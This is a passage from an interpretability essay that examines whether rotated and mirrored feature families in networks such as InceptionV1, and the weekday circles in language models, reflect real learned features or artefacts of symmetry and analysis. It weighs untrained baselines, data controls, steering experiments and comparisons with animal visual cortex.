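This shows that striped patches are a convenient way to describe what a convolution does, but not that training must produce them, since a convolutional layer can use any filter that fits in its grid. Hadji and Wildes tested the prediction by fitting striped patches to every filter in three trained networks, AlexNet, ResNet50 and VGG16. In AlexNet, the median error was below 0.04 in the first layer and below 0.02 in later layers. For comparison, adding about 6% random noise to a perfect striped patch produces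 an error of 0.04.

These fits are good, but small filters are easy to fit. A 3 × 3 filter has only nine numbers, and the model has at least three adjustable parameters. Unless the weights were rescaled first, filters with small weights would also have small errors whatever their shape. Fitting the same model to untrained filters and to filters from a network trained on noise would settle the question. Hadji and Wildes did neither, and relied on Linsker's older result for the claim about noise.

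### What changes when a network trains

Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) include an untrained baseline in *IRIS*, a study of orientation selectivity in vision transformers. They showed the networks striped patterns at 36 orientations, five degrees apart, with different stripe widths and positions. A unit counted as selective if its tuning was stronger than in at least 95% of versions with the orientation labels shuffled. The shuffled versions had the same choice of stripe widths as the real data, so picking the best width couldn't create selectivity by itself.

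About 5% of units should pass the label-shuffling test by chance. More could easily pass in an untrained network, because stripes five degrees apart look almost the same and nearly any network will respond to them similarly. This alone makes its tuning curves smooth, and shuffling the labels destroys that smoothness. The number of units that pass after training therefore means little until it is compared with the number that passed before training.

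Mohan and colleagues made this comparison for one large transformer, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, using checkpoints saved during its training. Early and middle layers ended with more selective units than in the untrained network, while deep layers ended with fewer. So training creates orientation selectivity in some layers, but even if a fair number of units in a deep layer pass the test, training may not have made them selective, because the layer had more selective units before training.

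The study also illustrates how an analysis can introduce symmetry. For some comparisons, the group trained sparse autoencoders on randomly rotated photographs. This removed natural photographs' bias towards certain orientations, which makes sense for a fair comparison of networks. But it meant the autoencoders were trained on symmetric data even where the network was not, so an even spread of preferred angles among their directions would be poor evidence of an even spread in the network. The comparison with the untrained transformer avoids this problem because it used individual neurons.

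Other work suggests that the architecture alone doesn't account for much of the symmetry. *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* (2025) reports that symmetric filters are absent from an untrained VGG-16 and appear with training. Training on objects, scenes or house numbers produced highly symmetric filters, but training the same kind of network to count heads did not. If convolution alone produced this symmetry, the task shouldn't matter so much. However, these results concern symmetry within a filter, not rotated copies in different units.

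The most thorough controls come from work on colour. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, trained 2,490 networks and looked for opponent units, which some stimuli excite above their baseline and others suppress below it. Networks with ordinary random weights had none. Some appeared when the researchers drew random weights with the same mean and variance as the filters of a trained network, so whether an untrained network has opponent units depends on how its weights are drawn.

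Shifting every hue in the training images by 90 degrees around the colour wheel moved one group of preferred hues by exactly 90 degrees, from orange-red to green. Randomly shuffling the red, green and blue channels of each image removed most of the colour-opponent units but left the spatially opponent ones. Networks trained to read house numbers, where colour hardly helps, also had fewer colour-opponent units. Colour tuning in these networks clearly depends on the training images, and probably to some extent on the task.

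Comparisons with untrained networks can also depend on how activations are scaled. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger (2026) originally found that an untrained network matched activity in an early part of human visual cortex better than a trained one. According to a revision note, this result isn't robust. The untrained network led by 0.030 in one version of the analysis but trailed by 0.011 after the units' responses were standardised. Scaling could likewise determine whether an untrained InceptionV1 appears to have a weak curve family or none.

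### When the symmetry is in the world

The best reply to the objection is that symmetry in the data is a fact about the world, and a network can learn it. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that supports both sides. The example uses word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from how often words appear near one another. How often two months appear together depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year, so the correlations have the same form as those on the ring, with twelve positions instead of four.

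They proved that under this condition, each principal component is a wave around the year, and that the waves come in sine and cosine pairs with equal variance. This is the general version of (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). The first pair arranges the months in a circle, and faster waves add ripples to it. If the correlation falls off exponentially with distance, the variance of the wave with *n* cycles is proportional to

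1 / (1 + π²n²σ²)

where σ sets how quickly the correlation fades, with half a year as the unit of distance. The predicted shapes match embeddings trained on Wikipedia and also the internal representations of large language models.

So far, this seems to support the objection. A circle of months, ripples included, follows from symmetric statistics and a method that treats every month alike. This also weakens any argument based on the ripples in the curve manifold of mixed3b, because we should expect similar ripples for any circular quantity whose correlations depend only on distance.

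But months do form a cycle, and the embeddings reflect more than how often the months appear together. Karkada and colleagues deleted all of that information, and with a vocabulary of 25,000 words and embeddings of 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order. The information came from other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

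The paper explains this with a real but hidden variable, the time of year, which affects many words at once and gives the statistics their symmetry. The deletion removed 144 of the table's 625 million entries, and the rest still carried the seasonal pattern.

Curve detectors can be genuine features even if they exist because the training images were symmetric. If ImageNet contains arcs at every angle and training produced detectors for them, those detectors still detect arcs, and the symmetry only explains why there are several. They might still not be genuine features if the network doesn't use them, or if they detect something else that is equally common at every angle, such as tick marks.

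The possibility that the analysis itself produced the family is more serious where it applies, because the family would then exist only in the researcher's description. It does not apply to the ten original units, but it can apply to families found by PCA, by autoencoders trained on rotated images or by group crosscoders.

### Curves are harder to get for nothing than stripes

Nearly all the evidence that rotated families can arise without a real feature behind them concerns stripe and edge detectors, which are the easiest detectors to produce. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* reports that three unsupervised learning methods all produced oriented, striped filters when trained on patches of natural images, although their selectivity varied. A striped filter is just a weighted sum of pixels, and pairwise correlations between pixels can be enough to specify it.

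A weighted sum can't do what the curve detectors do. Suppose that a filter gives +5 for a light arc on a grey background. If we swap light and dark around that grey, the filter gives −5, and ReLU turns this into 0. Yet the curve units in mixed3b respond to arcs largely regardless of colour and brightness. To get that behaviour, a network has to combine two filters with opposite preferences:

ReLU(5) + ReLU(−5) = 5 for the light arc, and ReLU(−5) + ReLU(5) = 5 for the dark one.

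This takes at least two layers and a matching pair of filters, and the network has to learn it correctly at each of the ten angles. Correlations in noise create no training pressure to do so.

The shape of the tuning curves is also evidence that curve detectors aren't PCA-style artefacts. When data are fully symmetric under rotation, a principal component generally contains a single wave around the circle. If we rotate a pattern in front of it, its response follows one sine wave and is as strongly negative at some angles as it is positive at others. A curve unit's response is a fairly narrow bump, which requires several waves added together, so a single principal component wouldn't produce it.

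The curve family is still not independent of simpler ones. Once early layers have line detectors at every angle, whether from the images or from the architecture, a later layer needs only one way of combining them into a curve detector, and symmetric data will tend to repeat that combination at every orientation. The rotation in the curve family might then be largely inherited from the line detectors. The arrangement of short lines along an arc would still need an explanation, and the obvious one is that the training images contain curves.

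### Controls that would separate the cases

Four controls would distinguish a family that comes for nothing from one that the network learned because it was useful.

| Control | Result if the family comes for nothing | Result if the network learned and uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Examine an untrained network | The family is already there | The family is absent or much weaker |
| Train on noise | The family appears anyway | The family doesn't appear |
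| Train on images in which some orientations are rare | The units stay evenly spread | The units become scarce at the rare angles |
| Silence or edit the units | Later layers and the final answers hardly change | Circle and spiral detectors change in the expected direction |

For stripes, the results are mixed. Linsker's cells appeared with noise alone, and Mohan's group found that training adds selective units in some layers and removes them in others. For colour, the hue-shifting experiment closely resembles the third control, and the tuning changed with the data.

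It is unclear whether anyone has run the first three controls on a curve family. The studies by Linsker, Hadji and Wildes, Mohan's group and Harris's group concern stripes or colours, and Gorton's paper on group crosscoders does not report testing an untrained network. The 2020 study of InceptionV1 mentions curve detectors in networks trained on photographs of places, but those photographs also contain curves at many angles, so this comparison can't distinguish a family with a real feature behind it from one without.

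The evidence that the network uses the curve units is better, though somewhat indirect. The units are connected by weights to later units for circles, spirals and other curved things, which is hard to explain if the family is an unused by-product. Editing the units' activations to mimic a rotated curve would be a stronger test. It would work however the family arose, because a network can learn to use detectors that first arose for other reasons.

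In the third control, an angle that is rare in the images is also less useful to the classifier. If the units became scarce at that angle, we would know that the family depended on the data, but not whether it followed frequency or usefulness. A better design would use artificial images in which arcs appear equally often at every angle, but only arcs in one half of the circle help to predict the label. If detectors formed only for the useful half, that would show that the family follows the task. If they covered the whole circle, the by-product hypothesis would be considerably more plausible for curves than it is now. InceptionV1 is small by current standards, so a modest research group could run this experiment many times.

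## How far does the argument reach beyond curves?

Curves are an easy case for the argument from symmetry. Neuroscientists had already found curve detectors in animals, so the Circuits researchers knew what to look for, and photographs contain arcs at every angle. Other features lack one or both of these advantages, so they are a better test of how far the argument extends.

### A family nobody expected

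Researchers working systematically through InceptionV1's early layers were surprised to find fifteen high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. Someone who expects curve detectors may count doubtful units as curve detectors, but nobody was expecting a detector for texture contrast. Some room for selection remains, because the researchers still decided by eye which units belonged together.

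*High-Low Frequency Detectors* tested the units on images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. The tests varied the angle of the dividing line and the ratio between the two frequencies, partly to check that the results for angle didn't depend on one particular pair of textures. Each of the fifteen units responded only within a limited range of angles, and together they covered all 360 degrees.

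Because these drawings contain no objects, a response to them can't depend on a hummingbird's feathers or a blurred garden. The bare arcs served the same purpose for curve detectors. The drawings don't show what the network uses the units for, though. Of the 20 units in mixed3b with the strongest overall connections to these detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. Much of the detectors' use is therefore to provide evidence of a boundary, although what excites them is a change of texture.

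The researchers found similar families in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. The preferred angles varied slightly between networks, but each family covered the full circle and appeared between 29% and 33% of the way through its network. In a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places, they found only three candidates, for changes running down-up, left-right and up-down, which is some evidence for the feature but not for a complete family.

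### Do brains have these detectors?

The closest match in a brain comes from the primary visual cortex of mice. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) showed awake mice 5,100 ImageNet photographs while recording thousands of neurons. They trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses, then used it to generate 20 images per neuron. The images differed from one another as much as possible, but each had a predicted response of at least 85% of the response to the neuron's best image. When the mice saw these images, the same neurons' real responses averaged 75% of the response to the best image, so the predictions were fairly good.

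For many neurons, the 20 images had two parts. One part always contained the same pattern, while the other could contain any piece of a particular texture. When the researchers built new images this way, the neurons responded 86% as strongly as they did to the original 20. Images made entirely of one texture reached only 31%. About 77% of neurons favoured finer detail in the variable part than in the fixed part.

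Ding's group then replaced the bird and the background in photographs of birds with striped patterns. According to the model, 99% of the neurons responded most to an image with a boundary between two patterns. The two sides differed only in the fineness of the stripes for 39% of neurons, only in their angle for 22%, and in both for 38%. As a control, the researchers ran the same procedure on simulations of the two classic types of cell in this area, which respond to stripes at a particular angle. Most of these simulated cells preferred a single pattern with no boundary, so the procedure doesn't create the preference by itself.

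Ding and colleagues write that the two-part structure closely parallels high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks, and suggest that brains and artificial networks may share this way of finding boundaries.

The parallel is good but incomplete. The mouse neurons need a fairly specific pattern on the fixed side, and putting random pieces of photographs there reduced their responses to 55%. By contrast, the inputs that supply the coarse side in InceptionV1 respond to coarse textures at almost any angle. The study also examines the structure of individual neurons, not whether their dividing lines point in every direction, so it is evidence that the feature recurs in mice but not that the rotated family does. The researchers already have a map of the two parts for each neuron, so measuring the angles of the dividing lines should take fairly little extra work.

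For curves, the best comparison is with area V4, an intermediate stage of the visual system in macaque monkeys. In *Clustered functional domains for curves and corners in cortical area V4*, Jiang, Andolina and colleagues (2021) recorded from 535 neurons in two monkeys. Neurons that preferred curves and neurons that preferred corners clustered in separate patches of cortex. The responses of 91.6% of the neurons depended on the orientation of the curve or corner.

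The researchers also showed the monkeys pieces of hexagons, which look much like curves but have straight sides. Neurons that strongly preferred smooth curves did not respond strongly to these. They are more selective than the curve detectors in InceptionV1, which respond fairly strongly to a well-placed angle and gradually more as the angle is rounded off.

The V4 neurons are less clearly rotated copies of one detector. Some preferred a particular radius while others responded to many, and they preferred arcs of different lengths. An orientation preference in each neuron also doesn't show that the preferences together cover the whole circle. Jiang and colleagues chose recording sites that contained both kinds of patch, so their percentages can't be assumed to apply to V4 as a whole.

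### What recurrence rules out

If a family appears in several networks, it was not an accident of one training run. Suppose the chance of such an accident is 1 in 10,000, as in the earlier invented comparison of four hypotheses. The chance of it happening in four independently trained networks would then be 1 in 10¹⁶. But a single family had already reduced the probability of the accident hypothesis to 0.02%, so the additional networks are mostly evidence against a hypothesis that few people still took seriously.

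Recurrence across networks is much weaker evidence against the other two rival explanations. If the units actually respond to something that often appears with the feature, such as tick marks beside curves, networks trained on similar photographs should learn to respond to it too. If rotated families are a by-product of symmetric images, the same images should produce them again. Because the four networks were trained on similar photographs, their agreement is not fully independent evidence.

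The mouse results rule out more of the possible shared causes. A mouse's visual cortex doesn't develop by learning ImageNet's labels, so neither the labels nor the training algorithm can be the shared cause. The researchers used ImageNet photographs to study the neurons, which could have steered the results towards the same features. However, in three more mice, a model trained on responses to video clips led to very similar images.

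Mice and networks still both receive images in which objects often differ in texture from their backgrounds. The Circuits researchers accept that high-low frequency detectors might not arise in a network trained on a suitably artificial set of images. A shared cause like this is a reason not to count each new network as fresh evidence about what the units detect or why the family exists, but it is no reason to doubt that the units detect changes in texture.

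### Why left-right pairs replace rotated families

In InceptionV1's middle layers, rotated families become less prominent and mirrored pairs become common. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah and colleagues show pairs of detectors for dog snouts, for S-shaped curves, and for a person beside an animal. (The S-curves are a special case. No rotation turns an S into its mirror image, so an S-curve detector would need a mirrored partner even in a complete rotated family.)

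Gravity and the way people take photographs explain most of this. A dog's left and right sides are nearly mirror images, so flipping a photograph of a dog facing left gives an ordinary picture of a dog facing right, almost the same as one taken from the dog's other side. Turning the photograph upside down gives a picture hardly anyone takes, because dogs usually stand on the ground and people usually hold cameras level. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* (Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues, 2024) gives essentially this explanation for the special status of left-right reflection.

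The outline of an upright dog contains short arcs at nearly every angle, along its back, belly, ears and paws. Early units respond to small patches of a photograph, so the patterns they detect appear in many orientations. A whole snout, which other units detect, mostly appears the right way up, facing left or right.

Whether the absence of rotated copies counts against a feature therefore depends on the images. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network has a 2% chance of learning rotated copies of a snout detector if the detector is genuine and a 1% chance if it is an accident. The chance of finding no copies is then 98% if it is genuine and 99% if it is an accident, so their absence is almost no evidence against the detector. For an arc detector, the chance of copies might be 90% if it is genuine and still 1% if it is an accident. Finding none would then be about ten times as likely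 if the detector was an accident.

A mirrored partner provides some support for a feature such as a snout detector, but less than a full rotated family does. Suppose a layer has 500 channels, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing by accident as any particular partner. The chance of finding a convincing mirrored partner by accident is then about 39%, while the chance of finding all nine partners needed to complete a family of ten is about 1 in 4,400, if the matches are independent. A mirrored pair therefore has to pass a much stricter test of similarity to count as strong evidence.

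Training can also make the mirror symmetry stronger than it is in the world, because many networks train on randomly flipped photographs. In *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (Tripp, 2016), several units in a late layer of AlexNet responded most strongly to two separate views of a rotating wire object. The paper suggests flipped training images as a possible reason.

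Late layers are a poor place to look for rotated families. When Tripp rotated pictures of a staple, a shoe, a car and a banana, the activity of most units in AlexNet's second-to-last layer peaked at several orientations, whereas neurons in a high-level visual area of the monkey brain usually have one peak. If each unit peaks several times per turn, a researcher rotating a photograph won't see activity pass neatly from one unit to the next, whether or not the units detect something real.

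### How training and pooling produce mirror symmetry

In one face-responsive area of the macaque brain, neurons respond similarly to left and right profiles but differently to a frontal view. Farzmahdi's group wanted to explain this pattern, found it in several convolutional networks as well, and traced it to two steps in the networks.

The first is equivariance to reflection, tested by flipping an image and checking whether each channel's map flipped with it. In a trained AlexNet, the match was best for left-right flips, weaker for upside-down flips, and weakest for quarter turns. In an untrained AlexNet, the gap between the two kinds of flip was smaller, so training produced part of it. The gap between upside-down flips and quarter turns was present without training and probably came from the test images.

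This test compares each channel only with itself, so a mirrored pair of detectors counts as a mismatch. A high score means a single channel responds to a pattern facing either way. Olah's group found a circuit that produces such a channel, in which left-facing and right-facing dog head detectors both feed a detector for dog heads in either pose.

The second step is pooling, which combines a channel's activations from different positions. Take one row of a channel that responds to noses in profile, facing either way. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a left profile gives

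(0, 7, 2, 0)

and the flipped image gives

(0, 2, 7, 0).

The average is 2.25 before and after the flip, so the pooled activation is invariant to it. With separate channels for left and right noses, the two averages would be 2.25 and 0 before the flip and 0 and 2.25 after it. A later unit would then have to combine the two channels to produce invariance. When the researchers replaced AlexNet's first fully connected layer with this kind of averaging, they got nearly the same degree of mirror symmetry.

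Farzmahdi and colleagues trained four networks with the same architecture to find out what about the training mattered, and tested them on computer-generated faces seen from nine angles.

| Training images | How the labels treat a mirrored image | Mirror-symmetric responses to faces |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs of animals and vehicles | Same class | Considerable |
| House-number digits | Mirrored digits are not part of the set | Very low |
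| The same digits, half of them mirrored | Same class | Considerable |
| The same digits, half of them mirrored | Separate class | Low |

The last two networks trained on identical images. If symmetric images were enough to produce mirror-symmetric responses, both networks should have developed them, but only the one whose labels didn't depend on mirroring did.

The labels affected whether the later layers could discard a stroke's direction, but this result doesn't show that mirrored pairs in the earlier layers depend on the labels in the same way. A network that has to tell a 7 from a mirrored 7 needs to detect strokes facing both ways, perhaps even more than one that can ignore the difference.

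An untrained baseline was important here too, because Baek and colleagues had reported mirror-symmetric units in networks with random weights. Farzmahdi's group confirmed that such units exist, but many units that met the original criterion had clearly lopsided responses. With a stricter criterion, a trained network had more than twice as many mirror-symmetric units in its first fully connected layer as untrained networks did.

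### Hue, scale and snout length

Olah and his colleagues use "equivariance" for many kinds of variation besides rotation and reflection. They acknowledge that some of these don't fit the mathematical definition, either because the transformations don't form a group or because they don't correspond to any simple operation on an image. The table sorts some of the cases.

| Change | Can a program apply it to any input? | Do the changes form a group? |
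|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Yes, apart from edges and interpolation | Yes |
| Left-right flip | Yes, exactly | Yes, with two members |
| Hue | Yes, though the result may look unnatural | Yes |
| Scale | Roughly, because shrinking loses detail | In principle, but detectors cover a limited range |
| Camera position | Only with a 3D model of the scene | Yes, for the camera's movements |
| Snout length | No | No |
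| Next weekday | Only where swapping the day makes sense | Yes, with seven members |

Hue is the closest analogue to rotation. A program can move every colour in an image the same distance around the colour wheel, and moving them back restores the original. InceptionV1 has versions of its centre-surround units for different hues up to its seventh or eighth layer. Shifting the hues by the right amount should move activity from one unit to the next, which is as definite a prediction as the one for curves. The main weakness is that shifted photographs can contain blue grass and green faces, so a failed prediction might mean only that the image was unlike anything in training.

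The argument is harder to extend to scale because scaled copies of a feature usually occur in different layers, with small circle detectors early and large ones later. In the equation f(gx) = g f(x), *g* would have to move activations from one layer to another, so the equation no longer describes a single layer. The range of sizes is also limited. If a network detects circles with radii of 5, 10, 20 and 40 pixels, doubling the size of an image moves activity from each detector to the next, but there is no detector after the largest one. Olah's group do have some evidence from the weights, since the pattern that combines small curves into a small circle detector reappears in a later layer for large curves and large circles.

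Changing the camera position is a transformation of the scene that can't be applied to a photograph, because a picture of the front of a car doesn't contain the information needed to show its back. The 3D models that Farzmahdi's group used avoid this problem, because a computer can render the same object from any angle and a researcher can then make a prediction for each view.

Equivariance applies to snout length only by analogy. InceptionV1 has separate units for short-snouted and long-snouted dog heads, and it is reasonable to call them variants of one feature. But no operation lengthens the snout in an arbitrary photograph, and it isn't clear what such an operation would do to a photograph of a clock. A researcher has to compare different photographs instead, and long-snouted dogs also tend to differ from short-snouted ones in their ears, fur and build. Any of these could explain why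 the units respond differently.

The prediction is much weaker for dog-head detectors that vary in snout length than for curve detectors that vary in orientation. If ten curve detectors are meant to cover a circle, someone can name a missing angle and look for it. Snout length doesn't return to its starting point as an angle does, and the family has no fixed step between members and no obvious point at which it is complete. Almost any two dog-head detectors will differ in some way that a person could name, so a search for such a family would be unlikely to fail. The same is true of a detector with a human version and a dog version. These families can still make a network easier to understand, but finding one is little evidence that anyone has described its members correctly.

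### The circle of weekdays

The best-known circle in language models represents the days of the week, whose activations lie around it in calendar order. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and shows that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use circles for days and months to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

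Shifts of the days of the week form a real group, in which moving every day forward by one returns to the start after seven repeats. In a simple question, someone can apply this shift by replacing "Monday" with "Tuesday", and the correct answer then moves forward by one day as well. In ordinary text, the swap doesn't always make sense, as in "Good Friday".

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, applied this swap to tens of thousands of short web page excerpts that ended in the name of a day, replacing that name with each of the other six. The rest of the excerpt shifted all seven activations together but did not rotate them around the circle. Replacing one day with another therefore has roughly the same effect on the activations whatever text comes before the day, which is close to what equivariance requires.

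However, the circle doesn't seem to be continuous. When Gupta's group edited an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B to move the activation steadily around the circle, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly in between. They also looked for something the gaps between days might represent. Adding a time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, whereas neighbouring days are between 44 and 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as a time of day did.

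The researchers then edited activations in sentences where the model had to predict an hour. Moving the activations part of the way towards the next day had almost no effect on the predicted hour. An edit of the same size along the difference between late and early times, a direction off the circle, changed it by one to two hours. This is good evidence against the earlier paper's conclusion that the circle reflects a continuous notion of time. The weekdays look more like seven separate features that happen to lie in a ring. Curves differ in at least one respect, because photographs contain arcs at all the angles between two detectors, while there is no day between Monday and Tuesday.

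Editing a later layer gave a smoother result. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a curve through the average activations for the seven days in layer 28 of the same model. As they moved along the curve, the model's preferred answer passed through the days in order. Moving in a straight line between two days made the model jump between days that aren't neighbours and sometimes favour unrelated words. Gupta and colleagues also found smoother changes at layer 28. Because this layer is close to the output, an activation halfway between two days may mean that the model is divided between two answers, not that it represents a time between them.

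These edits are the best evidence that the model uses its representation of weekdays, but that evidence doesn't depend on the representation being circular. Wurgaft and colleagues got the same orderly movement for letters of the alphabet and people's ages, which aren't cyclic and lie along open curves. The circular shape could also come from the statistics of text, and Gupta's group cite work by Feucht and colleagues in which a model represents a cyclic concept as a circle without computing with it. The predictable effect of editing the weekday feature is the reason to think it's genuine, and that reason would be just as strong if the seven days lay on a line.
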